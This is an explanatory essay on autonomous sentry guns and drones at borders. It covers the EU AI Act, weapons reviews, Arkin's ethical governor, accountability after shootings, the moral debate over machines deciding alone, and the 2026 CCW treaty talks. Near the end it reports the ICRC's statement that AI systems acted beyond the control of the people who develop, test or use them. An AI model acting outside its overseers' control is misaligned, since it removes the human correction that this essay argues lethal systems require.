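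The Act does not cover systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A drone that the army uses only for military purposes would therefore be exempt, but if the army lent it to the border police, the Act would apply to the police work. A government might try to avoid this by describing all border surveillance as national security. That argument would be weak for a drone that mostly finds people looking for work, but outsiders may have trouble learning what the drone does, because authorities register border systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

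Neither the AI Act's high-risk category nor its exemption gives anyone permission to shoot. An army drone exempt from the Act is still subject to human rights law and international humanitarian law, and arming a police drone may be unlawful even if the drone meets every requirement in the Act.

### Why a weapons review for war does not cover policing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Brehm thinks customary law arguably imposes the same duty on states outside the Protocol. The United States, which has not joined, reviews its weapons under its own rules.

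The reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target. They also examine how the armed forces plan to use it. For a sentry system, they need to review the drone, the software and the gun together, because a gun that has already passed review becomes a different weapon once the label a drone assigns to a target can trigger it.

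A state does not have to publish the result of its legal review. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily. It also asked them to review later modifications that have a "significant" effect on how a weapon finds, selects and attacks targets. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, wanted to remove the word "significant" because states could interpret it leniently. The concern is reasonable for software, because an engineer can greatly alter a weapon's behaviour by changing one number. On the invented migration route, a slightly lower alarm threshold might raise the share of harmless people flagged from 1% to 2%, which would mean about 100 more false alarms a year. But a state cannot sensibly repeat a full legal review for every minor change, such as a spelling correction on the operator's screen.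 It could instead run the same set of tests after every update and send the weapon back for legal review if the results changed.

A weapon that passes a review for war may still be unlawful for police, and police may lawfully use some weapons that are banned in war. International law forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it against riots. Hollow-point bullets, which expand on impact, have been illegal in war between states since the Hague Declaration of 1899, yet many police forces carry them because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another.

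The difference between reviewing a weapon for war and for police use is larger for a sentry gun. Reviewers assessing the gun for war can assume that many of the people it faces will be lawful targets, but almost nobody at a police post will be. For police use, reviewers would have to ask whether the gun can fire a single aimed shot, whether the operator can warn people first, and why a rifle or a patrol would not be enough. A machine gun that also fires grenades would probably fail that review.

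Article 36 refers to any rule of international law that binds the state, so a thorough reviewer could also consider human rights law. Brehm argues that IHL would never be the only law relevant to an autonomous weapon. However, Article 36 deals with means and methods of warfare, and no equivalent article requires a review of new police weapons. The closest text is the UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 comment on the right to life, in which the Committee opposes putting autonomous weapons into operation, in war or peace, until someone has established that their use respects that right. A state that moves a gun from the army to the border police should therefore carry out a new review before the police put it into operation.

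### Testing on the actual border

According to a SIPRI event note on UNODA's website, procurement is when states specify how people will work with a system, conduct legal reviews and check that it performs as promised. A buyer can demand test results before signing the contract, but has much less influence afterwards.

Tests at a manufacturer's site do not show how the system will perform on a particular footpath. Testers should use the same camera at the same height, in summer and winter, and include the people who use the path (shepherds, children and hunters with rifles) as well as actors playing attackers. They should also cut the radio link, delay the video and check that the gun stops when the operator tells it to.

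Showing that errors are rare requires a very large test. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 90% of its alarms to be right on the invented migration route, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 9,500. To demonstrate that rate, the testers would need about 28,500 harmless people to pass without a false alarm. About 10,000 people use the route each year, so the test would take almost three years, and a major software update could force the testers to start again.

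No border force is likely to run such a test. A few hundred trials may still be enough to show that the alarm is useful for deciding when to send a patrol.

### Written orders

After approving the system, the commander has to write down how the post may use it. An order to "protect the post" is too vague to limit much. A useful order for the peacetime encounter might allow the gun to operate from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. within a marked arc of 400 metres. It might allow only single shots, and only at a person the operator has personally seen threatening someone's life. It would also name the officers who may unlock the gun and expire after a week unless the commander renewed it.

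The order should also state which body of law is in force and what happens if that changes during a shift. Uncertainty about which rules applied counted against Greece after its coastguards shot Belal Tello. A border post can avoid this uncertainty by cancelling old orders whenever it issues new ones.

### Software that withholds fire

Engineers could build some of these limits into the gun. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks a planned attack before a robot can carry it out. According to Communications of the ACM, it determines whether a human-generated obligation to engage the target exists, and whether any active prohibition prevents the robot from proceeding. Both conditions must allow the shot:

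fire allowed = (at least one obligation applies) and (no prohibition applies)

The gun holds fire unless a rule obliges it to shoot, even if nothing forbids the shot. This is stricter than letting it shoot at anyone it is not forbidden to attack. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a design in which each rule has a logical form that the software can evaluate. If the governor intervenes, it warns the operator which rule the attack might break and notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for another plan.

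Arkin's 2009 book includes a scenario about a sentry robot in the Korean DMZ, simplified here and with rules added for illustration. A commander enters one obligation, to engage enemy soldiers who cross the demarcation line in a certain sector. The prohibitions bar the robot from firing outside that sector, before it has given a warning, or at civilians or anyone surrendering.

At three in the morning, the sensors detect a man 50 metres past the line. He is inside the sector, so the first prohibition does not apply. The gun broadcasts a warning and waits 20 seconds. If he raises his hands, the prohibition on attacking people who surrender applies, so the gun holds fire and alerts a guard. If he keeps walking, the governor must determine whether he is an enemy soldier. If the programmers decided that anyone who has crossed the line and ignored a warning counts as one, the gun fires, because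 the obligation applies and no prohibition does.

The man could have been a lost civilian, like the one who crossed the zone in 2025. The governor would have followed its rules correctly and still killed him, because the programmers used his location as a substitute for his identity. Similar substitutions affect most of the rules:

| Rule | What the software can check | What a person would still have to judge |
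|---|---|---|
| Stay within the permitted area and hours | Position and time | Whether the map and the order are still right |
| Warn before firing | Whether the loudspeaker played the message | Whether the person heard and understood it |
| Do not attack people who surrender | Raised arms, a dropped object | Whether they mean to surrender |
| Attack only enemy fighters | Location, and a uniform if visible | Which side they are on and what they are doing |
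| Avoid excessive civilian harm | How many people are near the target | Whether the military advantage is worth the risk to them |
| Fire only at an imminent threat | The direction in which a weapon points | Whether anyone is about to die and anything less could prevent it |

Only the first rule is easy to code. According to Brehm, Christof Heyns warned that applying the law involves value judgements that depend on context and are hard to turn into algorithms. One such judgement is whether harm is "excessive", since no sensor can measure how much military advantage would justify a villager's death.

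The programmers must also decide what the governor does when the picture is too unclear to show whether someone is surrendering. If it treats such cases as no surrender, it will shoot people whose surrender it failed to detect. Treating them all as possible surrenders is much safer, but the system will then hardly ever fire at a warm shape in the dark. The IHL rule on doubt about civilians supports this safer option, although adopting it would remove most of the reason for buying an automatic gun.

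According to Just Security, Arkin assumes for the sake of argument that all the other necessary technology already exists. His design therefore shows how software could apply rules to reliable facts, but the border drone's main difficulty is getting those facts. The design also fits war better than policing. Police have no standing obligation to shoot anyone, and a commander who entered such an obligation into the system in advance would be creating the kind of zone rule that is hard to defend under human rights law.

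A governor could still be useful as an extra safeguard on a gun that a person fires. It could block a shot outside the permitted arc, after the order had expired, or towards a friendly patrol, which are all conditions that software can check well.

### After the shot

The first duty after a shooting is to help the wounded. The UN's Basic Principles require officers to get medical aid to injured people as soon as possible, and the law of armed conflict requires the parties to search for and collect the wounded, including enemy soldiers. At an armed post, the commander must lock the gun before medics walk into its field of fire. The drone can light their way and watch for other danger.

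Someone also has to preserve the evidence that night, because many video systems record over old footage. The commander should copy both the original sensor data and the video with the software's labels on it, and store a copy outside the unit. Nobody should update the software, since investigators may need to run the same version on the same pictures. The AI Act will generally require agencies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but that may be too short, since Tello died about 15 months after the coastguards shot him.

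The state should investigate a death even if no relative complains. The standard guide is *The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death (2016)* (2017), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR). CGLJ's *Office of High Commissioner Launches Revised Guidelines for Investigating Unlawful Killings* explains that the guide is not legally binding but helps states carry out their binding duty to investigate. In peacetime, and during a war for deaths outside the fighting, that duty covers every death the state has caused, even if no one suspects it was unlawful.

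The rules differ for attacks in combat. The armed forces should assess any attack that appears to have caused casualties, including how accurate the targeting was. A full investigation is required if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime. If the suspected violation of international humanitarian law would not be a war crime, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) still calls for further inquiry, and for a full investigation if evidence of unlawful conduct emerges.

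The investigation must be prompt, thorough, independent and transparent. Investigators need the power to compel witnesses and demand evidence. They must be independent of the unit that fired and, for a sentry system, should also be independent of the manufacturer. This could be difficult, because the company's engineers may be the only people who can read the logs, and they have an interest in blaming the operator. The state could use the purchase contract to require a log format that outside experts can read.

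The investigators must look beyond the person who fired. They should identify any complicit officials in the chain of command, any reasonable measures that might have prevented the death, and any policies or failures that contributed to it. If the software mistook a walking pole for a rifle, they would need to find out whether earlier tests had shown the same mistake and who had read the results. An investigator can hardly do this work without traceability and explainability, which states dropped from the Geneva text in September.

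The dead person's family should be able to take part in the investigation. OHCHR recommends giving relatives legal standing, keeping them informed and, where necessary, paying for a lawyer. They should be entitled to have a representative at the autopsy. A state may keep some details of its sensors secret for security reasons, but not if secrecy would let those responsible escape punishment.

If the three people were still on the neighbour's side, the body and perhaps the long object would be there too. The duty to investigate applies to every state that may have contributed to the death, and states may have to cooperate. Police from the two countries could agree in advance how to exchange video and autopsy reports. Armies at war are unlikely to do so, and OHCHR accepts that a state may be unable to follow every part of the guide on territory it does not control. The state should then record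 why it could not and explain this publicly.

### The operator, the commander, the developer and the state

An operator who fires unlawfully can be guilty of a crime even if he was obeying orders. In February 1972, a 20-year-old East German border guard shot Manfred Weylandt, who was trying to swim across the River Spree to West Berlin. The guard's superiors gave him a decoration and a bonus. After reunification, a Berlin court convicted him of intentional homicide and gave him a suspended sentence of one year and ten months.

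The soldier complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the shooting had not been a crime when he committed it. In *K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001), decided on the same day as the case of the East German leaders, the court rejected this argument by 14 votes to three. It held that even a private soldier could not blindly obey orders that so clearly violated his own country's legal principles and international human rights. The judges in Berlin had taken his youth and indoctrination into account when they sentenced him.

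An operator at a screen could not rely on a "fire" recommendation any more than the guard could rely on his orders. He might have a defence if the software or his superiors had given him good reason to believe that someone was about to die. The guard had no such reason, because he could see that Weylandt was only trying to get away.

Commanders can be liable for orders they give far from the border. Klaus-Dieter Baumgarten headed East Germany's border troops and was a deputy defence minister. Each lower level of command issued further orders based on his annual ones, down to the guards and the soldiers who laid the mines. A court in Berlin sentenced him to six and a half years in prison for homicide and attempted homicide. In *Baumgarten v. Germany* (2003), the UN Human Rights Committee found that his conviction did not punish him retroactively.

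Baumgarten did not choose the individual victims, and some of the weapons worked automatically. His case is therefore useful against a commander who sets a gun to fire at everyone on a path and later says he never selected the person who died. But Baumgarten's orders were part of a policy of stopping people from escaping. A commander who makes an honest mistake about a gun's reliability is much harder to convict.

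A developer who hid bad test results could be prosecuted in some countries, but ordinary programming errors are mainly a matter for civil courts, where a claim may still fail. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over defective designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. The disclosure condition gives a developer a reason to report a classifier's weaknesses.

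The state is responsible under international law for the acts of its soldiers and border police, even when they exceed their instructions. It remains responsible when it lets software determine when to fire. But the victim's family may not be able to enforce that responsibility.

On June 7, 2010, a US Border Patrol agent standing in Texas shot and killed Sergio Adrián Hernández Güereca, a 15-year-old Mexican, on the Mexican side of the border. The boy's parents said he had been playing a game with friends, and the agent said the group had thrown rocks at him. The Justice Department did not charge the agent, and the United States refused to extradite him to Mexico. In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the parents could not sue him for damages under the Constitution. The majority said a cross-border shooting affected foreign relations and national security, which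 it preferred to leave to Congress and the president.

The court left open whether the shooting was lawful, and its ruling means that a family in this position may have no American court in which to find out. A human fully controlled the shot, so this gap comes from American law on damages, not from autonomy.

### Whether autonomy leaves no one responsible

Sparrow, the philosopher who doubts that soldiers could surrender to autonomous weapons, argued in 2007 that a war can be fought justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths. The programmers of an autonomous weapon may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong target, and they cannot control what it does after it has learned from new data. The commander cannot predict the weapon's choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that it would be unfair to blame any of them.

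His argument is weakest when applied to the commander. A commander who cannot predict what a gun will do but leaves it running beside a footpath is responsible for taking that risk. A soldier who buries an unmarked mine on the path to a school is likewise responsible, even though he did not choose which child would step on it.

States also reject the idea that responsibility passes to the machine. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots welcomed a sentence in the Geneva draft ruling this out (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). The final report, its chair told the United Nations, contains measures on responsibility and accountability. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient, while other countries want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability.

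A gap remains in criminal law. The International Criminal Court generally requires proof of intent and knowledge, so a commander who carelessly trusted a test report may not have committed a crime it can punish. Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but this rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a gun cannot commit one. If an autonomous gun killed a family, the state might owe compensation while no individual could be convicted.

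Human decisions can also lead to deaths for which no individual is liable. After the 2021 Kabul strike, for example, the Air Force inspector general found no violation of law. Autonomy could make such outcomes more common because it divides one decision among programmers, testers and officers, each of whom may have made only a small mistake. Defenders of existing law are right that someone remains liable, but often it will be only the state.

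States could reduce the problem by requiring one named officer to accept responsibility each time someone activates the weapon. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) built a prototype "responsibility advisor" for this purpose and examined what should happen when an operator overrides the software. This acceptance would mean little if the officer had no time to read the test results and no power to refuse. Stop Killer Robots similarly argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

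Sinclair proposes strict civil liability for lethal errors by autonomous police machines, so a victim's family would not have to prove that anyone was careless. This would compensate the family and give the police a financial reason to test the system properly, but it would not identify a culprit. It would have helped the Hernández family only if the law also allowed claims from across the border.

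### The records for the three people

If the operator shot one of the three people, the investigator would need different proof in each version of the encounter. In peacetime, the evidence must show an imminent threat that nothing less could have stopped. On the front line, it must show why the operator believed the person was an enemy soldier. During the ceasefire, the investigator would also need to know which body of law the commander thought applied. The same records would help in all three cases:

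- the original thermal video, with accurate times, from the first detection until the medics arrived
- a recording of the operator's screen, including the software's labels and any delay in the picture
- the gun's log, showing its mode, who unlocked it, who fired and how many rounds
- the software version and settings, with the test results for that version on this border
- the legal review of the drone and gun as one system, and any separate review for police use
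- the written orders in force that night and any messages that changed them
- recordings of the loudspeaker warnings and the radio calls to the patrol
- the autopsy report, the bullets and the long object, with a note of where each was found

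## Whether a machine should be allowed to decide alone

Some people think it would be wrong to let a sentry system kill anyone by itself, even if it passed its legal review, kept perfect records and made very few mistakes. Others think it would be wrong to keep such a system off a border if it killed fewer innocent people than guards do. The law does not settle this disagreement, particularly in war, when it permits some killings that a decent soldier would refuse to carry out.

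### A killing that nobody decides on

Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur who opposed armed police drones, made the best-known case for prohibition in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He conceded that autonomous weapons might one day obey the law of war and save lives overall, and that they would not kill out of revenge or panic. He still thought it might be inherently wrong to let them choose whom to kill, because machines "lack morality and mortality". A gun that fires because a heat pattern fits its target profile has none of a soldier's understanding of death, or his knowledge that he will die himself, so it cannot weigh the life it takes. Heyns wanted a human being to make that decision and live with it afterwards.

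Governments have raised the same objection. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Egypt's representative told the committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people. The committee also heard that an algorithm might determine what is legal but never what is ethical.

Supporters of a ban also value a guard's ability to disobey. On the night of November 9, 1989, thousands of East Berliners gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing after a confused announcement about new travel rules. Harald Jäger, a senior officer, repeatedly telephoned his superiors but got no useful orders. Shortly before midnight he opened the gates on his own authority. An automatic system instructed to stop every unauthorised crossing would not have opened them. A government that depends on human guards has to consider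 that they may refuse an atrocious order. This protection is unreliable, since the guard who shot Manfred Weylandt in the River Spree could also have refused but did not.

The UN human rights office has also warned that autonomous weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). A ban would leave these groups fewer factories and arsenals to buy or steal from, though a cartel could still build its own.

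### The girl with the goats

In his 2018 book *Army of None*, former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre describes a case that many opponents of autonomous weapons find persuasive. In 2004 he was with a sniper team on a mountainside near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. After sunrise, a girl of about five or six came up from a village with two goats and walked slowly around the team, often glancing at the soldiers. They heard chirping, which they later realised came from a radio she was using to report their position to the Taliban. Soon after she left, fighters arrived and a gunfight followed.

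The soldiers later discussed what to do if something similar happened again, and nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre thinks shooting her would have been legal, because the law sets no minimum age for direct participation in hostilities and scouting for an attack counts as participation. He also thinks it would obviously have been wrong. He argues that a robot programmed to attack every lawful target would have killed her.

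His reading of the law is plausible but disputed. The Red Cross guidance on direct participation says that soldiers may use only the force they need, even against a lawful target. Its example is an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who radios targeting information to an attacking air force. Soldiers who firmly control the area may be able to capture that person, so they should not simply shoot. Some military lawyers reject this restriction. If it is right, soldiers would have had to take the girl's radio rather than shoot her if they could have done so safely. The rule on doubt also protects a child whose role is unclear, and the soldiers understood the chirping only afterwards.

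Scharre's moral point holds whether or not the law protected the girl. If it did, a machine would have had to recognise this from very little evidence; otherwise, only the soldiers' own sense of what was right protected her.

Sparing someone can lead to other deaths. In June 2005, a four-man team of US Navy SEALs in the same border region released some goatherds who had come across them. Fighters attacked soon afterwards, and 19 Americans died, 16 of them in a helicopter sent to help. Nobody has established that the goatherds gave the team away, and killing harmless herders would have been a crime. But a commander who asks soldiers to spare scouts asks them to accept this kind of risk.

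### Guns without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who proposed the ethical governor, begins his argument with a 2006 US Army survey of American troops in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating them, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. A machine, he argues, does not get angry about a dead friend, and it has no life to protect, so it can wait until a suspect shoots.

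Arkin thinks a machine could also avoid the human error of seeing only what one expects to see. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had convinced themselves that a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing. The drone crew in Uruzgan made a similar mistake about the convoy.

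Arkin argues that if machines could follow the law better than soldiers do, armies would have a moral reason to use them, because civilians would benefit most. But he does not support using them everywhere, and he backed Heyns's call for a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He expected early uses to be narrow missions, such as guarding the perimeter of the Korean DMZ.

The case for letting a machine decide alone looks strongest in a closed military zone. The army can fence the ground and post warnings, so most people can avoid the gun by staying out. The soldiers it replaces no longer have to patrol among mines, and during a mass assault a gun that fires without waiting for its operator might save everyone at the post. But a defector may have no other way out, and climbing a fence does not mean he has agreed to be killed. A supporter could answer that in open war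 armies already shell such ground without seeing who is there, and nobody expects a shell to be able to spare anyone.

### Banning some systems and limiting others

Cordula Droege, the ICRC director responsible for international law, wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons outright, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), which draws on an interview in the Guardian. She considers a ban on machines that target human beings the most important. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or control, and limit the rest.

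This approach applies the ban where the moral objection is strongest and the military need is usually weakest. Heyns's objection hardly applies to a gun that fires only at uncrewed drones, and speed matters most against those targets.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already contains a rule of this kind. In 1995, states agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. Range-finding lasers remained legal, but armies must take precautions to avoid blinding people with them.

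A similar ban on autonomous guns would be harder to check, because the same turret might fire at drones in one mode and at people in another. States would also have to decide whether the ban covers the drones in Ukraine that Qubit describes, in which AI takes over for the final approach to the target. If a pilot has picked out one particular tank, the software only has to hit it, but the software is choosing targets itself if it may switch to another when it loses the first.

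People who call for "regulation" can mean different things by it. The ICRC's proposed rules would effectively ban an automatic gun on a footpath, while other supporters would let an army use the same gun under limits on time, area and targets.

### Whether the machine or the policy violates dignity

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that autonomous weapons threaten dignity in a way that other weapons do not, because a machine has no attitude towards the people it kills and so cannot insult them. Someone who dies under an artillery barrage gets no more consideration than someone a robot shoots. On this view, if anyone violates the victim's dignity, it is the people who installed the weapon and decided what it should attack.

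A human decision to fire does not always show more respect for the person targeted than an automatic one. On the East German border, guards with rifles and devices that fired automatically served the same policy of stopping people by any means, and that policy was equally contemptuous of fugitives whether a guard or a tripwire set off the shot. Requiring a human to approve a machine's choice of target may not add much respect. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male, as one source alleged about Israel's Lavender system, has hardly considered the person's life.

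The machine still makes a difference, because whoever writes its settings has to decide about people nobody has seen yet. A guard who receives the same brutal order at least sees the person before he fires, and may notice something the order did not anticipate. A commander who replaces the guard with an automatic gun chooses to give up that chance. The dignity objection therefore seems right about policies that kill people for fitting a description, and an automatic gun carries out such a policy more completely than a guard would.

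In peacetime, the objection to letting a machine decide alone to kill largely matches the law, since police need a reason to shoot that particular person at that moment. The objection is less decisive in war, where soldiers may already kill people they know only as members of the enemy's forces. An opponent of autonomous weapons therefore has to explain why selecting targets by profile is worse than shelling coordinates on a map. One possible answer is that the artillery gunner chose to fire that barrage at that hour for a reason he could give. This answer is much stronger against an autonomous gun left running all night than against one that an officer switches on for two minutes during an attack.

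### Whether mercy can be written into orders

A commander could require that a weapon never fire at a child or at an unarmed person who is walking away. Armies already issue orders that are stricter than the law, and engineers could program some of them into a weapon. Such rules would have an advantage over human mercy, which can vary from one soldier to another. In his memoir of the First World War, Robert Graves recalls seeing a German soldier taking a bath behind the enemy lines. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German.

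Nobody can list in advance everything that might make a soldier hold fire. George Orwell wrote that he once had a clear chance to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War. The man was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow creature and not a Fascist. Adding a rule about trousers to a gun's software would not solve the problem, because the next soldier would have a different reason for holding fire.

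Even a simple rule about children would be hard to apply. A thermal camera at 300 metres may show a small person without showing whether that person is six or sixteen. An enemy who learned the rule could also send more children as scouts. Human soldiers face the same problem, but they can move, hide or take a scout's radio, while a fixed gun can only fire or hold fire.

Commanders should write rules for showing mercy in the situations they can foresee, because those rules also protect people from merciless guards. For situations they can't foresee, they need someone at the post who is free not to shoot. A person who can only approve or stop the gun's shots is enough, as long as he is actually watching and has time to act.

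### Whether fewer deaths would be enough

Suppose guards along one border wrongly kill ten people a year, and automatic guns would wrongly kill four. Anyone who rejected the guns would have to accept six more deaths a year to keep a human involved. Heyns could reply that some ways of treating people are wrong however many lives they save, as most people believe torture is. But it would be hard to defend that view to the family of someone shot by a panicking guard. If the figures were reliable and there were no third option, they would be a very strong argument for the guns, at least in war.

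There is usually a third option, in which a guard decides when to fire and software can block the shot. If software can recognise six of the ten wrongful shots well enough not to fire them, it can probably also stop a guard from firing them. Wrongful deaths would still fall to about four, and could fall further if the guard also caught some of the software's mistakes. The post would still need a way to overrule the software in an emergency. Compared with this arrangement, full autonomy adds speed, independence from a radio link and lower staffing. Those may matter a great deal to an army, but they are not the moral advantages that Arkin describes.

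Remote control also removes much of the operator's fear while leaving the decision to a person. But distance alone is not enough to prevent mistakes. The crew that misjudged the Uruzgan convoy was in Nevada and faced no danger.

The total number of wrongful deaths also depends on how many guns states install. Stop Killer Robots warns that autonomous weapons are relatively cheap and could multiply quickly, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. In the invented example, the automatic guns cut wrongful deaths per post by 60%. If their low price led the state to arm three times as many posts, the total would rise from 10 to 12.

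Nobody has published data from a real border showing whether autonomous guns or human guards make fewer mistakes. Arkin's survey shows that soldiers often behave badly, but it does not compare them with machines. On a peacetime border, the state can also reduce wrongful deaths by not mounting a gun on the tower, and it would give up few lawful uses of force by doing so.

### What the review conference agreed

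States were supposed to turn this moral argument into rules at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. Talks continued past 4 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026). Russian procedural objections had already forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings that week. Before the conference, Excélsior reported that Russia was trying to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there.

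The compromise gives the group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The result in 2028 could therefore be either a treaty, or a declaration that states can legally ignore.

Some delegates objected to a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Associated Press report in WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the word as "elaborate". *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), from Paraguay's ABC Color, describes the outcome as an agreement to open formal negotiations. This overstates the outcome, since the ICRC publicly regretted that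 the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

### Where the states stand

The conference worked by consensus, so each of the 128 parties could block a decision. ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles and says they objected most to making the future instrument binding.

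In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States wrote that international humanitarian law already provides the framework of prohibitions and rules for autonomous weapons in armed conflict. It said states should work out how that law applies, and it had proposed draft articles with several other countries to do this. That submission predates the current administration, but the opposition to binding rules has continued. In October 2026, the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior. A supporter could argue that a text the main military powers accept will change more weapons than a treaty they refuse to join.

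Russia objected to the General Assembly's involvement as well as to new rules. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), its delegate explained why Russia had voted against that year's resolution, which he said had an "unacceptable goal". Russia prefers to keep the subject in the Geneva expert group, where it has a veto.

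Israel voted with both countries against the 2026 resolution. It objected in September to wording that might imply ongoing human control, which is consistent with its vote, since a binding rule of that kind could restrict systems it already builds. China abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China keeps its position deliberately ambiguous by supporting a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

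On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations before the conference. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) put the number at 130. The campaign counts every country that has ever expressed support for a binding instrument, including some outside the CCW, which probably explains much of the difference.

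These countries do not all want the same treaty. Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but the elements states agreed on in September do not include this ban. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some systems and regulate others. After the conference, the ICRC said that AI systems had shown in 2026 that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, and that states therefore had no time to lose.

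### The votes in New York

On October 29, 2026, three weeks before the conference, 163 states voted for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, according to Excélsior. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The newspaper says the vote took place in the General Assembly, but the ICRC says it was in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. The full Assembly normally votes some weeks later.

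Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the previous year's committee result, and the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the Assembly's result.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 6, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 1, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
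| First Committee, October 29, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support in the committee grew by seven votes in a year, but such resolutions are not binding. Voting for negotiations also does not commit a state to accept a ban or any other binding text.

States can start negotiations under the CCW without consensus. Under Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (now at least 65) agree, he must convene a conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots counts 66 parties that have said they are ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

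That is just enough on paper, but a government willing to negotiate from a text may still not want to force a conference on the great powers. Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same way as the Convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could argue that it would have a veto there too.

States have negotiated a weapons ban outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) before. When CCW talks failed to produce a full ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, a group of governments negotiated the Ottawa Convention within about a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and five countries near Russia have since left, but most of the world's states still accept the ban.

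### Why a Geneva treaty may not reach the border police

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers armed conflicts between states and, for parties that have accepted a 2001 amendment, conflicts with armed groups. It does not cover riots or isolated acts of violence. The December 2025 draft from the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons repeated this limit in its definition of an autonomous weapon, which began "Within the scope of the application of the CCW". The group kept those words in brackets because states had not agreed on them.

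If the final instrument has the same scope, the rules will apply to soldiers firing across a front line but not to police who install the same gun on a peacetime border. The rules are needed more at the peacetime border, since most borders are at peace and the state almost never has a right to kill the people who cross them.

*A Hazard to Human Rights*, published in April 2025 by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons that would apply in peacetime, including to law enforcement, as well as in war. It argues that an autonomous weapon could not judge whether force was a last resort or talk a frightened person into disarming. At a protest, it might mistake peaceful people for violent ones, and fear of it could keep others at home. Biased data could expose some groups to more mistakes, and developing and using the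 weapon could require surveillance that violates privacy. Victims might be unable to hold anyone responsible.

People at a border may not speak the guards' language, and the training images for a drone's software may contain few people dressed like them. They also have less political influence than the country's citizens, so a government may feel less pressure to correct a system that endangers them.

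Human rights law already forbids most of the shots an automatic border gun would fire, but a treaty could also stop a state from buying the gun. Families usually invoke human rights law after someone has died, and the Hernández case shows that relatives across the border may not find a court that will hear their claim.

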